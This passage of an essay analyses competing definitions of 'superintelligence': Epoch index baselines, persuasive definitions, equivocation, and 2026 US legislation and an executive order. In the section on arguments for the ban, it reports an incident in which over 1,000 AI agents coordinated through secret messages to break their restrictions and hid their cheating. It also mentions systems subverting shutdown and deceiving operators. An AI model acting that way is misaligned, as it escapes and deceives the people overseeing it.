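The starting level $B_0$ and the date have both dropped out. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. A model exactly on either trend would not meet the definition. If progress slowed to 10 points a year after Claude Fable 5, the best model of June 2036 would be 100 points ahead of it and would not meet the definition either, whereas at 16 points a year every new top-scoring model would.

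The results also depend on small differences in release dates. GPT-5.2 Pro passes by a wide margin, 18.43 points ahead of o1-mini, because it came out on 11 December 2025, just under a year after o1 (17 December 2024). If OpenAI had released it a week later, it would have had to beat o1, and its lead would have been 12.40 points. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one day short of a year after OpenAI released o3-pro (10 June 2025), which scores 147.51. If Claude Fable 5 had come out a day later, its lead would have been 14.97 points, and it would have failed.

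The scores are too uncertain to show whether Claude Fable 5's true lead over o3 is more or less than 15 points. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76.

Epoch also recalculates the index as new results come in. Most scores differ by less than a point between the July and September editions, but that is enough to change some verdicts. Claude Fable 5 led o3 by 13.90 points in July (161.00 to 147.10), so it failed the 15-point test in that edition, but it passed in September. Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro in July, by 155.55 to 154.72, and just behind it in September, by 154.98 to 155.07. Claude Opus 4.6 fails the 15-point test in both editions.

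### The choice of date

A dated baseline avoids most of these problems. If the threshold is defined as "15 points above GPT-4", it stays at 141.19 in that edition of the index, and a model that reaches it keeps its status when a better model appears. But the choice of date can still decide whether a model qualifies. The next table keeps the 15-point margin and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | Its score | Threshold | First model to reach it |
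|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.19 | 141.19 | o1, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.00 | 145.00 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.67 | 157.67 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 |
| o3, April 2025 | 147.06 | 162.06 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.00 | 165.00 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The choice of baseline can decide whether superintelligence already exists, even when the index and the margin stay the same. On 1 September 2026, if the baseline was GPT-4, superintelligence had arrived in 2024, and even GPT-5.4 Nano, a small and limited version of OpenAI's main model, had achieved it. If the baseline was GPT-5, no model had yet come within two points of the threshold.

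There is no natural starting date. Bostrom used the early twenty-first century because that was when he was writing. The release of GPT-4 is a reasonable choice because that model led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. The release of GPT-5 is just as reasonable for measuring recent change.

Naming the model is not always precise enough either. Epoch gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of 126.19 and the June 2023 update 121.92. That difference of about four points is more than a quarter of the margin.

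### The case for relative definitions

These problems are a reason to compare AI only with people, but a human standard stops being informative once machines have passed it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, so we have to play this year's chess program against last year's to find out whether it is better. If AI reaches that point in most fields, "better than every human" will describe many systems with very different abilities, and we will have to compare the systems with each other to tell them apart.

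A second argument is that banks, schools and software companies build their defenses around the attacks and cheating they already know. A new system's effect on them depends on how far it goes beyond the systems they prepared for, and its lead over a human expert is a poor guide to that. A bank may have more trouble with a mediocre forger using a completely new method than with one who is slightly better than last year's forgers.

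Software security offers some evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities without human help, and partner organizations used it to find and fix bugs before the model's public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the model came out. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase, but it is consistent with many of these flaws having gone unnoticed because earlier methods couldn't find them. If so, the jump in capability over earlier tools created the urgent work.

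On this argument, measuring speed is an advantage of the 15-point test. If an institution needs about a year to adapt, the difference between this year's AI and last year's is roughly the change the institution has not yet adapted to.

This works only if the institution adapts every year. Suppose that AI improves by 10 points a year and a bank last updated its defenses three years ago. The bank now faces systems 30 points beyond what it prepared for, even though no single year's improvement reached the test's 15-point threshold. The right baseline for this bank is the date of its last update, so a bank that updated at a different time would need a different baseline.

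### The case against relative definitions

The main objection to these definitions is that the meaning of "superintelligence" changes as AI improves. When somebody says that a system is "far beyond current AI", a reader has to know when they said it to understand the claim. Someone reading it ten years later may overlook the date and picture the systems of their own time.

A definition relative to current capabilities can make forecasts confusing. Suppose an interviewer asks experts every January when AI will be 15 points better than it is now. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the correct answer is always about 13 months. Experts who give that answer will be right every year, each time about a different threshold. But a newspaper could report that superintelligence has been a year away for a decade and conclude that the experts keep getting it wrong. Averaging the answers, or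 checking whether experts have become more optimistic, would be meaningless.

Fixing the baseline solves this only if the measure stays fixed too. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on its own Intelligence Index, scored GPT-6 Astra at 53 in September 2026. The company's regularly updated page, *GPT-6 Astra*, now lists the same model at 57, presumably because the index or the testing has changed. Someone who had predicted in September that a model would reach 57 by a certain date could now claim success without any new model.

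On the forecasting site Manifold, people can bet on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which pays out according to the scores that Epoch reports at the end of the year. If Epoch changes its method or rescales the index so that the scores mean something different, the rules let the person who settles the question adjust the scores to make them comparable or declare the result ambiguous.

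The greatest weakness of a moving baseline in a law is that developers can get around it in small steps. Just after GPT-4 came out, a law could have banned the release of any model that scored more than 15 points higher on Epoch's index than the best model already available at the time of its release. In the index's September edition, no new leader since GPT-4 has beaten the previous leader by as much as 7 points. The law would therefore have blocked none of them, although together they raised the best score by 36 points between March 2023 and June 2026. A rule with a dated baseline, such as "no more than 15 points above GPT-4", would have applied from o1 onward.

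### When each reading is defensible

A dated baseline is the right choice whenever people need to check a claim later, as with a law, a bet or a forecast. It should name the exact systems in the baseline, the edition of the index and the margin before anyone knows which systems will pass. Bostrom's definition refers to "any current cognitive system", and a system could only ever meet it if "current" means current at a fixed date.

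A moving baseline without a margin, like the one in the UK definition, makes sense for duties that should always fall on the leading developers. A government may, for example, want the most capable models to undergo safety testing, whatever their level, because people understand those models least. The government still has to specify how close to the leading model a model must be to count. "Frontier" is a good word for models defined this way, because people expect a frontier to move.

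Comparing a system with the best one from a year earlier can give useful warning that AI is changing faster than institutions can adapt, provided that the interval matches the time they need. It would be a mistake to call a system superintelligent because it passes this test, since the result depends on how quickly AI improved that year, and a weak system can pass when a much stronger one from a slower year would fail.

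The phrase "far beyond whatever now exists" is defensible only as a description of future systems. Researchers can use it when planning for such systems, as long as nobody later applies it to a system that has already been built.

None of these readings compares models with people, as most people would expect from the word "superintelligence". Epoch's index ranks models against one another, so a model could score 15 points above last year's best and still do worse than an ordinary person at many tasks. To conclude that it surpasses people, we would have to test people too, and decide whether they may use AI.

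## How a definition can settle the question in advance

A definition settles a question in advance if no test result could change the answer. It can do this by being so weak that existing systems already meet it, or so strong that no system ever could. It can also include the consequence people are arguing about, such as danger, wisdom or self-improvement, which then becomes true by definition. Both enthusiasts and skeptics can use all three kinds of definition.

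### Definitions that are too weak, too strong or loaded

If superintelligence means outperforming people at some intellectual task, it has existed at least since the pocket calculator. An enthusiast can use this definition to announce that the age of superintelligence has begun, and a skeptic can use it to argue that we have lived safely with superintelligence for decades. Neither claim is evidence about a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

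At the other extreme, a skeptic might require a superintelligence to answer every question correctly. Nothing can reliably predict a fair coin toss, so this definition makes superintelligence impossible, and the skeptic doesn't need to examine any machines to reach that conclusion. The same definition would suit a company facing a ban on superintelligence, because none of its products could fall under the ban.

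The verb "know" causes similar trouble. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts a low standard of knowledge, which we often meet, with a high one, which we never meet. Someone who thinks we know a great deal and a skeptic who thinks we know nothing may differ only in which standard they use.

A definition is loaded if it includes the claim in dispute. If superintelligence means AI that people cannot control, then superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, but we still don't know whether a very capable AI would be a superintelligence. A definition can also guarantee a reassuring conclusion. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes "general wisdom". If being wise requires having decent aims, no superintelligence could have terrible ones. But a machine with terrible aims and every other ability would be just as dangerous, even though it wouldn't count as a superintelligence.

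*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to settling the question by definition. Bostrom holds that a very intelligent machine could have an absurd goal, such as turning the universe into paperclips. The essay replies that if intelligence means having essentially all human cognitive abilities, it includes pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own goals. It argues that a machine that did these things well would be extraordinarily unlikely to care only about paperclips. One commenter objected that people can understand literature deeply and have a talent for moral philosophy and still want terrible things. I think the commenter is right that more argument is needed.

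 The definition guarantees only that the machine can reflect on its goals, and leaves open whether reflection would change them.

### Persuasive definitions and true Scotsmen

People compete for the word "superintelligence" partly because of the feelings it evokes. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described this kind of competition in "Persuasive Definitions", a 1938 paper in *Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new meaning "without substantially changing its emotive meaning" (Stevenson, quoted in Aberdein 1997, *Persuasive Definition*).

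CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. One criticizes the friend's education, conversation and literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other can reply that true culture is originality, which the friend has. They still agree about what the friend is like, but the second speaker wants him to receive the admiration that goes with the word "culture". Aberdein takes a cruder example from the novelist Aldous Huxley, who joked that for the brewers' trade papers "true temperance" meant a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

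"Superintelligence" is an attractive word to redefine because Good and Bostrom taught readers to associate the idea with humanity's last invention. A company can redefine it as "better than the median adult on our tests" and still inspire awe, and a campaigner can apply it to an ordinary chatbot and still inspire dread. Stevenson also described the reverse technique, the persuasive quasi-definition, which changes how people feel about a word without changing its meaning. Someone who calls a superintelligence "just a tool" may agree with others about its abilities and only want them to worry less.

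A related trick protects a general claim from a counterexample. Flew (1975), in *Thinking about Thinking*, imagines a Scottish chauvinist who reads about a sex maniac in Sidcup, England, and declares that no Scot would do such a thing. A week later he reads that a Scot from Aberdeen has behaved even worse. Flew thinks he should withdraw the claim or limit it to most Scots. Instead he says, "No true Scotsman would do such a thing!"

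Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* explains that protecting a claim by redefining its terms makes it uninformative. "All swans are white" is informative but false. If the speaker refuses to call a black bird a true swan, then "All true swans are white" is true, but we learn only how the speaker uses the word. The page also discusses the Alcoholics Anonymous handbook's claim that no real alcoholic ever recovers control. If recovering control proves that a person was never a real alcoholic, we can't be sure that any living drinker is one.

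The claim that no true superintelligence would make a silly mistake has the same defect. If a machine made one, we would have to stop calling it a superintelligence, however capable it was. We could be sure that a machine had been a superintelligence only after it was permanently shut down, because until then it might still make a silly mistake.

Narrowing a word is sometimes reasonable, though. Love of All Wisdom (2014), a philosophy blog, gives the example of denying that animals with lungs are truly fish. Biologists have good reasons to separate whales from fish whether or not anyone is arguing about them, while the chauvinist excludes MacSporran only because MacSporran proves him wrong.

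### Motte and bailey

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named another maneuver after a type of medieval castle. People lived in the bailey, an area of desirable land, and retreated under heavy attack to the motte, a mound with a dark, damp stone tower, until the attackers gave up. Someone using a motte-and-bailey doctrine makes an exciting claim that is hard to defend (the bailey), retreats when challenged to a dull one that is easy to defend (the motte), and returns to the exciting claim once the criticism stops.

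One of Shackel's examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that "truth is already power". Foucault also wrote that we should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and distributing statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition in Foucault's text, and the exciting claims turned into mundane observations about social institutions. In another passage, he labeled fourteen expressions by the sense of "truth" they involved. He found Foucault's special sense in eight, the ordinary sense in three, and both at once in the other three.

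A defender could reply that Foucault was proposing a theory of truth, not merely redefining the word. Shackel answers that the theory would then be false, because any belief, including the belief that the sun goes round the earth, would be true if a society produced it in the right way.

A company could use "superintelligence" in the same way. Its chief executive tells investors that superintelligence will cure most diseases and that the company has built it. When a reporter asks for evidence, the executive says the word only means scoring higher than most people on a set of tests, but later repeats the claim about diseases to investors. A skeptic does much the same by telling the public that AI can't think and so poses no danger, then telling critics that the claim was only that AI doesn't think exactly as people do.

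This accusation is fair only if the same person holds both positions. If one researcher makes the bold claim and a colleague makes the modest one, they may simply disagree.

### Where the argument breaks

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses as if it had only one. It can make the following argument look valid:

> 1. Superintelligence is here or near.
> 2. Superintelligence would cure most diseases.
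> 3. So cures for most diseases are here or near.

The conclusion does follow if "superintelligence" means the same thing in both premises. But the evidence for the first premise may be a set of test results, while the second is plausible only for a machine that far surpasses every scientist. With the two senses labeled, the gap is visible:

> 1. Superintelligence in the weak sense (beating most people on certain tests) already exists or soon will.
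> 2. Superintelligence in the strong sense (far surpassing the best people in nearly every field) would cure most diseases.
> 3. So cures for most diseases already exist or soon will.

The argument needs another premise to connect the first two. That premise could be that any weakly superintelligent system will soon lead to a strongly superintelligent one. Alternatively, weak superintelligence might be enough to cure most diseases by itself, which would make the second premise unnecessary. Either could be true, but neither follows from the test results.

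The missing premise can be uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives weak superintelligence a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2030. She gives it a 30 percent chance of soon leading to the strong kind, and gives the strong kind an 80 percent chance of then curing most diseases. The chance of cures by this route is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22 percent. Somebody who overlooked the change of meaning would leave out the 30 percent and get 72 percent.

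A skeptic can make the same mistake in the other direction by arguing that superintelligence is a long way off and that AI can't do serious harm without it, so AI won't do serious harm for a long time. The first premise may be true if superintelligence means a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. But under that definition, the second premise is false if Sotos is right that software with superhuman ability in biotechnology alone could be dangerous.

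*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom equivocates among three senses of "intelligence": the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. It rates how likely four of Bostrom's predictions are under each sense, and admits the ratings are vague and subjective.

| Prediction | All human tasks | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
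|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence rises very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| The machine gains all six "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It can have absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It doesn't change its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four predictions likely. The first row concerns self-improvement. Good pointed out that a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also, by definition, beats them at building AI. The essay argues that exponential growth also requires a single quantity that rises faster the more of it the machine has. A commenter replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once. That seems right, but each would still have to keep improving, or the slowest might hold back the rest.

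Benthall identifies a premise that would make the growth explosive. In Bostrom's model,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $I$ is the system's intelligence, $dI/dt$ is the rate at which it rises, $O$ is the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. A more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself, so $O$ rises with $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that $R$ may rise too, because a system might make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for the rest.

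As an invented example, suppose $O = 2I + 1$, with time measured in years. If $R$ is always 1, a system with an intelligence of 10 gains 21 units a year, and one with an intelligence of 100 gains 201. If $R = I + 1$, they gain about 1.91 and 1.99 units a year, and no system ever gains more than 2. A machine growing steadily could still surpass every human, but there would be no explosion. Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs the premise that a system gets better at improving itself faster than improvement gets harder. Benthall rejects that premise, arguing that a machine can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own software and then needs faster hardware and better data, which may become harder to get. Benthall concedes that this argument isn't decisive, but no definition of superintelligence can settle the matter either.

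### Choosing a definition afterwards

Even if every available definition is reasonable, somebody who chooses among them after seeing the results can usually get the preferred answer. Suppose that a company could use any of ten definitions of superintelligence, and that its new system has a 20 percent chance of meeting each one. Suppose also that the definitions are independent, so that meeting one makes the system no more or less likely to meet another. The chance that it meets at least one is

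$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

The company therefore has an 89 percent chance of being able to announce superintelligence. With four definitions, the chance would be 59 percent. Readers of the announcement see only the definition that the system met and can't tell how many others the company tried.

A skeptic has even better odds of finding a definition that the system fails, because the chance that it meets all ten is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. The company and the skeptic could both make accurate announcements about the same system by choosing different definitions.

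Real definitions overlap, which usually makes the company's chance lower than 89 percent. If the ten definitions formed two groups of five, and all five in a group always gave the same result, the chance would be 36 percent. It would be 20 percent if all ten always gave the same result, or if the company committed to one definition before the test. Alternatively, the company could publish all ten results, and readers would learn that the system had met, say, two of the ten definitions.

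### Tests for a loaded definition

It is hard to prove that somebody has cheated with a definition. Shackel complains on the Practical Ethics blog that intellectual dishonesty in general is hard to prove, because most ways of cheating take hard work to describe. The following tests don't require us to know anyone's motives.

One test for a verbal dispute is to replace the disputed word with its definition and see whether the dispute survives. Chalmers begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north, east, south and then west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it, behind it and then on its other side. Once we separate these meanings, there is nothing left to argue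 about.

Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and asking both sides to state their disagreement without it. If each side has its own definition, we can give the two meanings different labels, such as "AGI-1" and "AGI-2". In the 2023 argument over whether language models were already AGIs, AGI-1 could mean a system that attempts many kinds of task, and AGI-2 one that also does them reliably. If the two sides agreed on how reliable the models were, the dispute was mostly about the word.

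The dispute between Tegmark and Mitchell is harder to dissolve. Even without the word "superintelligence", Tegmark thinks machines are close to outsmarting people, and Mitchell thinks today's systems are nowhere near general human abilities. But we may have to ban "close" and "near" as well, which Chalmers's method allows. If Tegmark means that it will take only a few years, and Mitchell means that the difference in ability is large, both could be right, provided AI improves quickly enough. They could then argue about how quickly it will improve.

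We can't always set the word "superintelligence" aside. Chalmers notes that the meaning of "murder" matters when a court has to apply a law, and that calling an act "torture" can change how a community treats it. A legislature that bans superintelligence has to decide what the word covers, even if everyone agrees about what each machine can do.

Another test is whether the claim could turn out to be false. Someone who says superintelligence has arrived should be able to describe a result that would have shown otherwise, and someone who denies it should be able to describe a possible machine that would qualify. The pocket-calculator definition fails the first requirement because the calculators already exist, and the one that demands perfect prediction of coin tosses fails the second because no possible machine could meet it.

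We can also ask whether the author would keep the definition if the result reversed. If the company's model had failed the ten chosen tests, would the company have accepted that it wasn't superintelligent? We can't observe that, but we can apply the definition to a rival's model and see whether the company accepts the result. If it treats its own model's score as proof but calls the same score meaningless for a competitor, it probably wouldn't have accepted its own model's failure.

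### Definitions for a purpose

One objection is that every definition serves a purpose, so it is naive to complain that somebody chose one for a reason. Philosophers call the deliberate design and improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering". Chalmers similarly suggests asking what roles we want X to play, and what could play them, rather than what X really is. For most contested philosophical terms, he expects to find several useful concepts and little reason to argue over which one gets the word.

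A safety regulator and a labor economist have good reason to use different definitions, because the regulator may want to identify systems that could cause a disaster, and the economist those that could replace most workers. Each definition can serve its purpose whether or not a particular system qualifies, just as a driving test can keep bad drivers off the road whether a particular person passes or fails. But a definition written to make one company's model qualify decides the answer before anyone examines the model.

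For a persuasive definition to be legitimate, Aberdein requires its author to make the theory behind the new meaning clear, justify the change, and explain why an existing word should have that meaning rather than a newly coined one. He accepts Gandhi's definition of victory, on which the defeated do not hate the victor, because it suggests how one might argue for using the word that way. Keith Burgess-Jackson had proposed allowing redefinitions that settle borderline cases and have a theory behind them. Aberdein objects that a new theory can itself create the borderline cases, so this proposal would permit nearly anything.

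Science also changes the meanings of words. When the followers of Copernicus redefined "planet" as a body that orbits the sun, critics could accuse them of changing the subject. Aberdein notes that the Copernicans could easily answer by pointing at the planets. There is no agreed example of superintelligence to point at, so an author who redefines it has to show that the new meaning preserves the core of the old one. That is hard to do if the new definition drops the requirement to outperform people in nearly all domains.

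### The AI effect

Enthusiasts complain in turn that skeptics keep changing the standard for intelligence. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. Chess is the usual example. Many people thought it required intelligence until Deep Blue beat the world champion, and then decided that it required only fast calculation.

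The complaint is fair when a skeptic behaves like Flew's Scotsman. Suppose she says that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion, and then Deep Blue does. She can accept that Deep Blue is generally intelligent or admit that her claim was false. Flew recommends withdrawing the claim, which is reasonable here because Deep Blue could only play chess. But if she insists that no *truly* intelligent machine would win by calculation, she has protected her claim by changing its meaning.

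Revising a definition doesn't make a failed prediction correct. If a skeptic said that machines would never write a publishable novel and one does, her prediction was wrong, even if she now thinks that writing a novel doesn't require intelligence. If she has replaced her test each time a machine passed it, it is fair to ask her to name the next test in advance and agree to accept the result.

Enthusiasts also change the definition of superintelligence, usually to make it easier to meet. If someone promised a machine that would far surpass people at nearly everything and now celebrates one that surpasses them at programming, they should admit that their prediction has not yet come true.

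## Definitions in orders, bills and contracts

Within one week in September 2026, a bill in the U.S. Congress and an order from President Donald Trump each described superintelligence. The bill would punish people who build it with up to 20 years in prison. The order uses the name for artificial intelligence in general, so the term covers systems the government has used for decades.

### Executive Order 14434

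Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), on 29 September. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to the full text in Hindustan Times, the order gives "Super Intelligence" the definition that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code.

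That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have given them. A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them, and so does software that recommends films. The definition sets no comparator, margin or coverage, so superintelligence exists by stipulation and no test result could show otherwise.

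A government can decide what the words in its own documents mean. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tariff purposes, although botanists call them fruits. The order is not evidence that machines have surpassed people, just as the tariff is not evidence about botany.

The order argues that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. It says the leading systems not only imitate or automate parts of human intelligence but also amplify human ingenuity and make new forms of creativity possible. Trump had given another reason at the United Nations a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

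Hindustan Times says the aim is to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community. If that is the aim, the order contains a persuasive definition, because it applies an impressive word to ordinary software.

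The order has little legal effect so far. *What's In A Name* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that it changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, because under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he didn't mention any punishment.

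The borrowed definition may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities the order describes. The adviser must also assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for AI. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. The White House does not appear to have published one by early December, so it is unclear whether the adviser delivered it.

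Only Congress can change the statute, but a change could have large effects because other laws rely on its current definition of AI. Suppose a law requires employers to disclose when they use AI, under that definition, to choose job applicants. If Congress replaced the definition with one that covered only the most powerful models, an employer using simpler software might no longer have to disclose that use.

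The adviser also faces a difficult choice about whether the definition should cover spam filters. Including them would not reflect the capabilities that the order describes, since a spam filter doesn't amplify anyone's ingenuity. But if the definition left them out, agencies would have no official name for them, because the order directs agencies to stop writing "AI".

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

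The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

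Sanders and Casar had not yet released the full text of their bill when they announced it on 3 September, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By the time they introduced it on 23 September, they had given at least three descriptions of superintelligence: one in the announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*; one in an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*; and one in the later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

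| Description | Cognitive ability | Or power |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" | Can "overthrow human governments" |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | "Match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" |
| Orlando Advocate, release of 23 September | "Exceeds" humans "across most domains" | Can "destroy or disempower humanity" |

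The bill seems closer to the later wording. The Associated Press received it before its release, and its report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, paraphrases the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The paraphrase doesn't mention systems that only match people, but it doesn't specify how many domains a system must exceed them in. A court would apply the bill's exact words, which may differ from all of these descriptions.

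The early wording sets a lower bar than most definitions of AGI, because a system could match people across a broad range of tasks and still do worse than they do in most domains. A leading chatbot in 2026 can translate, write software, summarize contracts and solve university mathematics problems at least as well as most adults. If those tasks count as a broad range, and "human" means an ordinary adult, the early wording would ban products already on sale. It also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard, which could include a weaker model that would reach it with better tools.

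The later wording is harder to meet, but whether it covers current systems depends on the comparator. Suppose that researchers test a system in 20 cognitive domains and get these results:

| Compared with | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median adult | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| The best specialist in each domain | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Under the early wording, the ban would probably cover the system whichever people it is compared with. The system matches or exceeds the median adult in 17 domains and the best specialist in 12, and either number could count as a broad range. Under the later wording, the ban would cover the system if "human" means the median adult, whom it exceeds in 14 domains. If "human" means the best specialist, the system would be legal because it exceeds them in only 6. None of the three descriptions specifies which people count, although the choice could determine whether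 someone goes to prison.

None of these definitions requires the large margin that Good and Bostrom specified, so a system could meet the later wording by narrowly beating people in 11 of 20 domains. Many systems that Genewein and colleagues would place between AGI and ASI would therefore be illegal.

A system can meet the clause about power without outperforming people in most domains. A program that could only design viruses might be enough to destroy humanity, so the clause would cover the dangerous savants that worry Sotos, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. That is a good reason to include the clause in a safety law, although "superintelligence" is then a misleading name for what the law bans. The early summary also mentions "undermining" the US government, which could describe a program that merely writes effective propaganda. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

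This clause is also difficult to test, because researchers can't let a system try to take over the country to see whether it succeeds. They would have to rely on smaller experiments that test whether it can, for example, hide its plans or break into a copy of a computer network. A regulator would need to decide in advance which results were enough to satisfy the clause, or every case would depend on a disagreement about how to extrapolate from them.

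By comparison, the trigger for the temporary pause sounds easy to apply. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same figure as in the European Union's AI Act. Developers can estimate this number before they train a model, but they may not know how the model compares with people until they have built it. If the ban applies to development, a company could commit the crime before it could test the model.

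### Arguments about the ban

The sponsors' main reason is that companies are losing control of what they build. Their announcement cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained access to the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to pause or stop development if their safeguards proved inadequate, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

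Some employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and argued against "playing such games". Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

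Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' statements give this objection considerable support. According to the announcement, the ban would cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Roll Call reports that it would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Axios reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating, which sounds very much like an ability to deceive humans.

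The sponsors could reply that they want to reach some current systems. When they introduced the bill, Casar said it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons. He also told reporters it would not pause all AI. A bill can consistently ban both superintelligence and certain weaker systems. Calling the weaker systems "precursors" helps, because it makes clear that they aren't superintelligent.

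But the precursors also need careful definitions. A poker program that bluffs has the capacity to deceive humans, so a broad definition could send its programmer to prison. To avoid this, the bill would have to limit the term, for example to systems that deceive their operators about the systems' actions.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Others argue that a ban in the United States would let China take the lead. The sponsors respond that they would seek international agreements, which Sanders compares to nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

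The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Landes lists the bill as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and says both versions are in committee. They will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the bill, and could revise the definition.

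### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the 2025 statement

A 2025 bill has a definition similar to the early summary's, but much less depends on it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, especially close attention would go to systems that can work for long periods without human help, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and "potentially self-modify" to escape human control.

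If a system must have all three features, this definition is narrower than the early Sanders–Casar summary. "Most domains" is stricter than "a broad range", and a system that only answers questions, however well, would not qualify because it doesn't operate autonomously for long. But the word "potentially" makes the third feature easier to satisfy, since it is hard to prove that a capable system could never modify itself.

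A vague definition does less harm when it leads to an evaluation than to a ban. If the program examines a harmless system by mistake, the developer loses time and money, but the examiners learn that it is harmless. A ban that mistakenly covers the same system could send the developer to prison. A low threshold therefore makes sense for closer inspection, and a higher, more precise one for criminal penalties.

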